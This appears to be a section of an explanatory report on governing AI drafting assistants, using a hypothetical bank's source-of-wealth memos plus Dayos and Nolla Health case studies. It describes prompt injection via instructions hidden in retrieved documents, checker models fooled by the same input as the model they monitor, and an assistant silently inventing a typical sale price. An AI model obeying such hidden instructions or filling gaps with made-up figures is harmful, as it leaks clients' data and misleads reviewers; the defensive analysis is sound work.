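| A hidden instruction sends data out | Prevent, if every route out is closed | Detect known routes | No effect | Records, if it covers outgoing requests |
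| A memo contains a material error | No effect | Detect how often it happens | Prevents some | Records |
| A reviewer approves without reading | No effect | Detect, with planted errors | No effect | Detects |
| Engineers browse clients' finances in the log | Prevent, if they cover the log | Detect | No effect | Causes it |
| The client's documents are forged | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
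| Reviewers forget how to write a memo | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

At most one control prevents each harm in the table. If the access limits fail, a careful reviewer will not stop the leak. Nor will access limits prevent a wrong sale price, even if they work perfectly.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes the same point with a model of an insurer's assistant, using made-up detection rates. Requests for documents the user isn't allowed to see always get past the language model and the filters on its input and output. Only access control on the documents stops them, and it lets 2% through. An instruction hidden in a retrieved document succeeds 80% of the time against the language model alone. Adding an input filter lowers that only to 76%, because the filter doesn't check retrieved documents. An output filter brings the rate down to 42%, and having a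 separate model with no permissions read the document cuts it to 4.2%. The filters also block 4.9% of legitimate requests, which would mean 490 wrongful refusals a month at the hypothetical bank's volume of 10,000 queries.

Forged documents defeat all four controls because each control relies on the client's file being genuine. If a client forges a sale contract for $2 million, the assistant copies the figure correctly, a tester marks the draft as accurate, and the reviewer finds that the memo and the contract agree. Somebody has to check the sale with a source the client does not control, such as a company register.

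### From 50 flawed drafts to eight

Of the bank's 1,000 memos a month, 50 have a material error. Reviewers catch 60% of those and sign the other 20. Suppose the bank adds an automatic check before the review, such as a second model that compares each claim with its source, and this check catches 80% of the flawed drafts (another invented figure). Staff correct those 40, and ten flawed drafts reach the reviewers.

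If the reviewers catch 60% of the ten, four get through:

50 × (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.6) = 4

This multiplication is valid only if the two controls are independent, meaning that reviewers catch the errors the check missed as often as they catch other errors. They probably catch them less often, because the errors that remain tend to be subtle, such as a loan mentioned only in a footnote. If reviewers catch 20% of those, eight flawed memos get through instead of four.

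Reviewers can have a catch rate of 60% overall and 20% on the subtle errors, as this breakdown shows:

| | Errors the check catches | Errors the check misses | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed drafts | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Reviewers would catch | 28 | 2 | 30 |
| Reviewers would miss | 12 | 8 | 20 |

Reviewers working alone catch 30 flawed drafts, but the automatic check catches 28 of those, so adding reviewers to the check catches only two more. A bank that multiplied the two miss rates to estimate how many flawed memos get past both controls would expect half as many as it actually signs.

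Reviewers who catch 60% overall could still catch all ten that the check misses, if they are very good at spotting that kind, or they could miss all ten. It is therefore worth choosing a check whose weaknesses differ from the reviewers', even if its catch rate is a little lower.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives two common reasons why controls fail together. A model used as a judge may be fooled by the same input as the model it checks if both come from the same family. Two filters may also both pass text in a script that neither can parse. For memos, a shared input is probably the greater danger. If the scanning software misreads a figure, the drafting model and the checking model both use the wrong figure, so the check misses the error. A reviewer has to open the original page to see the mistake.

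The check also cuts the share of flawed drafts that reviewers see from 5% to about 1%, and people miss more errors when errors are rare. Reviewers may also be less careful because they know the drafts have already been checked automatically. Their catch rate could therefore fall below 60%, even if the remaining errors were no subtler than the ones the check caught.

The bank can measure the overlap by planting errors in drafts and giving reviewers only the drafts that pass the check. If it plants errors in 250 drafts, about 50 should pass. If the reviewers catch ten of those, their catch rate on such errors is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 33%. If ten genuine flawed drafts reach the reviewers each month, between seven and nine would then get through.

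### When review costs more than it saves

Without the automatic check, the reviewers catch 30 flawed drafts in 750 hours a month, or one every 25 hours. With the check and the overlap described above, they catch two in the same time, or one every 375 hours.

The check itself takes much less staff time. Suppose it also flags 4% of the 950 sound drafts, giving staff 78 flags in total to look into. At 15 minutes each, this takes about 20 hours a month and reduces the number of flawed memos signed from 20 to eight, which is under two hours for each one avoided.

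The bank still needs human review, even though on these figures dropping it would raise the number of flawed memos only from eight to ten. The compliance reviewer also decides whether the evidence is good enough to accept the client, which the check cannot do. Reviewers could make better use of their time by looking in the original documents for what the draft leaves out, instead of repeating the comparison of figures with sources.

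Whether the assistant saves time at all is a separate calculation. It does so only if

time to write by hand > time to request and correct the draft + extra time to check it

Bank of Singapore's memos pass this test easily. The ten days a memo used to take probably included waiting, but even if the actual work was only eight hours, the assistant saves seven of them. That would pay for nine extra reviews of 45 minutes. (The compliance review does not count as extra, since a handwritten memo needs one too.)

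An assistant is less likely to save time on short documents. If a manager can write a letter in six minutes, but needs one minute to request a draft and seven to check it against the file, the assistant adds two minutes to her work. It then appears to save time only if she skips the check. This is most likely when checking a text means reading the same sources as writing it.

### How much control a drafting assistant needs

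Gartner warns against applying the same controls to every AI agent. IT-Online quotes Gartner analyst Shiva Varma, who argues that restricting simple agents too heavily slows delivery and drives "shadow development", where staff build tools without approval. He wants controls on "observe" agents to be "lightweight and targeted", because the main risks are data exposure and inaccurate output. He recommends somewhat more control over tools that draft.

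Gartner also predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps they discover after something goes wrong. This prediction supports stricter controls on autonomous agents, but it doesn't show that light controls are enough for assistants.

Reavis calls the risk of tools that only inform minimal, but he still wants controls on their output and on leakage. He would also give more autonomous systems closer management attention. A business owner might approve a system that acts only after approval and review it once a year, while a highly autonomous system would need executive approval and perhaps a weekly review.

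The six national cyber agencies are much more cautious. In May 2026 they advised using agentic AI only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A source-of-wealth memo is sensitive, so this advice would rule out the memo assistant if it counts as an agent. It may count as one because it works through several steps on its own between the upload and the draft, although it leaves any action with outside effects to a person.

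Several of the agencies' reasons also apply to assistants that only recommend or draft. These assistants are vulnerable to prompt injection too. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance also warns that a model given documents may still rely on what it learned in training, often without showing this in its answer. If a client's file lacks a sale price, for example, a memo assistant could fill in a typical one. The guidance's examples of excessive permissions include a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings, which could do harm without write access.

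Other reasons depend on the system's ability to act. An assistant cannot approve a payment or delete firewall logs, and someone has to read its drafts before they are used, so it cannot outpace human monitoring the way an agent can. Errors can still spread from one system to the next, as the agencies fear, but only after someone approves the memo and another system uses it.

The agencies' reasons for protecting sensitive data therefore apply almost fully to assistants, while their reasons for not letting a system act unattended mostly do not. The memo assistant needs access limits and leak tests as strict as those for an agent that reads the same files, but it does not need an agent's emergency stop for payments.

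Much of the disagreement comes from ranking systems by autonomy alone. Gartner's scale and Reavis's can both put a tool that answers questions about the canteen menu at the same level as one that searches tax returns. IMDA assesses more factors. It treats autonomy and task complexity as affecting how likely a failure is, and sensitive data and a field's tolerance for error as affecting how much harm a failure does. By that method, light controls suit the canteen tool, while the memo assistant needs strong ones despite its low autonomy. Gartner is right that excessive controls push staff towards unapproved tools, which is a good reason to keep the canteen tool's controls light.

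### Signs that an assistant has become an agent

An assistant can gain autonomy through updates and small changes made for convenience, without anyone deciding to give it more. In a similar scenario from the cyber agencies, an organisation checks a procurement agent's permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output, and an attacker later uses its excessive access to change contracts.

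| Change | How it can happen | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A write tool | A vendor's update adds a function for editing records | Try to edit a dummy client record with the assistant's account; the database should refuse |
| Automatic sending | An administrator sets the drafts folder to email every new file | Save a marked draft, approve nothing for two days and check whether a copy has left the folder |
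| Memory | The vendor turns it on by default | Give the assistant an invented fact in one case and ask about it in another; the answer should not contain it |
| Approval in bulk | The review screen gains an "approve all" button | Search the log for approvals by one person less than two minutes apart |
| Drafts that nobody refuses | Reviewers come to trust the assistant | Send reviewers five drafts with planted errors; they should refuse at least one |

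An assistant is by definition no longer low-autonomy once a write tool or automatic sending lets it affect anything outside itself without waiting for a person. Adding memory does not change its status, but it would invalidate leak tests that assumed sessions were separate.

When a reviewer approves memos in bulk, every memo carries the reviewer's name, even though the reviewer hasn't considered each one. Reavis treats approving actions in batches as a higher level of autonomy than approving each action. His levels concern actions that the AI carries out after approval, but the reasoning also applies to memos if approving one automatically opens an account.

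The last test uses planted errors because a run without refusals can happen by chance. At the running example's override rate of 3%, the chance of no refusals in 100 memos is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so such a run would be suspicious. If only 1% of drafts were flawed and reviewers caught 30% of those, the chance would be 74%, and the same run would be very weak evidence of a problem. Planting five errors is a clearer test, since reviewers who catch 60% of errors would miss all five only about 1% of the time.

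If a test fails, the bank should switch the new feature off until someone with the authority to approve it has done so.

### Two planned moves to more autonomy

Some organisations increase autonomy deliberately. Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, replaced its system for internal IT requests with an AI agent, which cut its licensing costs by $121,000 a year. According to IMDA, Dayos first scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step.

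| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve them with the user's confirmation; a reviewer audits a selection biweekly |
| 2 | 30% | Diagnosing failed connections, correcting data mappings | Diagnose and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, permission modifications | Nothing |

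The tiers are sensible in outline, but Tier 1 may be riskier than Dayos assumes. Dayos treats Tier 1 actions as fully reversible, but withdrawing access granted by mistake does not help if the person has already read the files. User confirmation also gives no protection if the user is an impostor asking for somebody else's password. And granting an access request normally changes a permission, which is a Tier 3 action, so much depends on how the agent classifies each request. IMDA gives no error rates for any of the tiers.

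In Utah, Nolla Health is moving a single task through stages instead of dividing tasks into tiers. Its app asks adults with acne to complete a questionnaire and scan their faces, then produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out the company's plan:

- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient receives it. This lasts at least four weeks.
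- For up to 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This lasts at least eight weeks.
- After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case involving an escalation or a side effect.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and to get the state's written approval before moving to the next stage. The agreement lasts 12 months from launch and does not endorse the technology. Nolla may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output, so it has a financial reason to find errors even when nobody is sampling that output.

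Dayos bases autonomy on how much harm a mistake could do, while Nolla bases it on how well the system has performed so far. Nolla's approach produces evidence before each step toward autonomy, which Dayos's does not require. But Nolla's physicians judge a prescription the AI has already written, and doctors tend to accept such advice, so some of the 95% agreement could be automation bias. The two physicians may also make the same mistake if both rely on the same face scan. Asking them to choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice would be a better test.

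### Whether a sample would find a rare serious error

The safety targets can detect frequent problems but not rare ones. If physicians' true rate of agreement with the AI were 92%, the AI would still reach 95 agreements in 100 patients almost one time in five. By the rule of three, finding no serious adverse events among 100 patients is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, and finding none among 500 is consistent with a rate of up to 0.6%. If the AI made a serious error for one patient in 1,000, it would have a 61% chance of getting through 500 patients without one.

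The monthly sample is weaker still for this purpose. Suppose, using invented figures, that the app issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and one contains a serious error. A 10% sample has a one in ten chance of including it. The earlier stages take at least 12 weeks, so sampling can last about nine months before the agreement expires, unless the state extends it. Over those nine months, the sample has a 61% chance of including at least one of the nine errors. If the physician recognises 60% of the errors she sees, the chance of finding at least one falls to 43%.

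A sample is much better at detecting common errors than rare ones. If an update caused mistakes in 5% of prescriptions, a month's sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one. Reviewing every reported side effect catches many of the rare errors, since a patient with a severe reaction will probably report it. Neither method reliably finds harm that the patient does not notice, such as a treatment hiding the signs of another illness.

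Doctors raised a similar objection to an earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, then about 10% at random. The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected that every refill needs a clinical reassessment, and that without one patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the AI must pass difficult cases to a physician, and that patients and pharmacists can always ask for one. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the incidents reported so far carried at most "minor-to-moderate risk" to patients. That is encouraging, but incident reports may miss patients who stay on a drug that no longer suits them.

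The hypothetical bank would face the same difficulty if it wanted to let simple memos, such as those for clients whose wealth comes entirely from salaries, skip the compliance review. To be reasonably sure that fewer than one in 1,000 had a material error, it would need to review about 3,000 such memos and find no material errors. At 300 a month, that would take ten months of full review by people who would have noticed any errors. After that, the bank would have to rely on samples alone to find errors, because a false memo has no side effects for the client to report.
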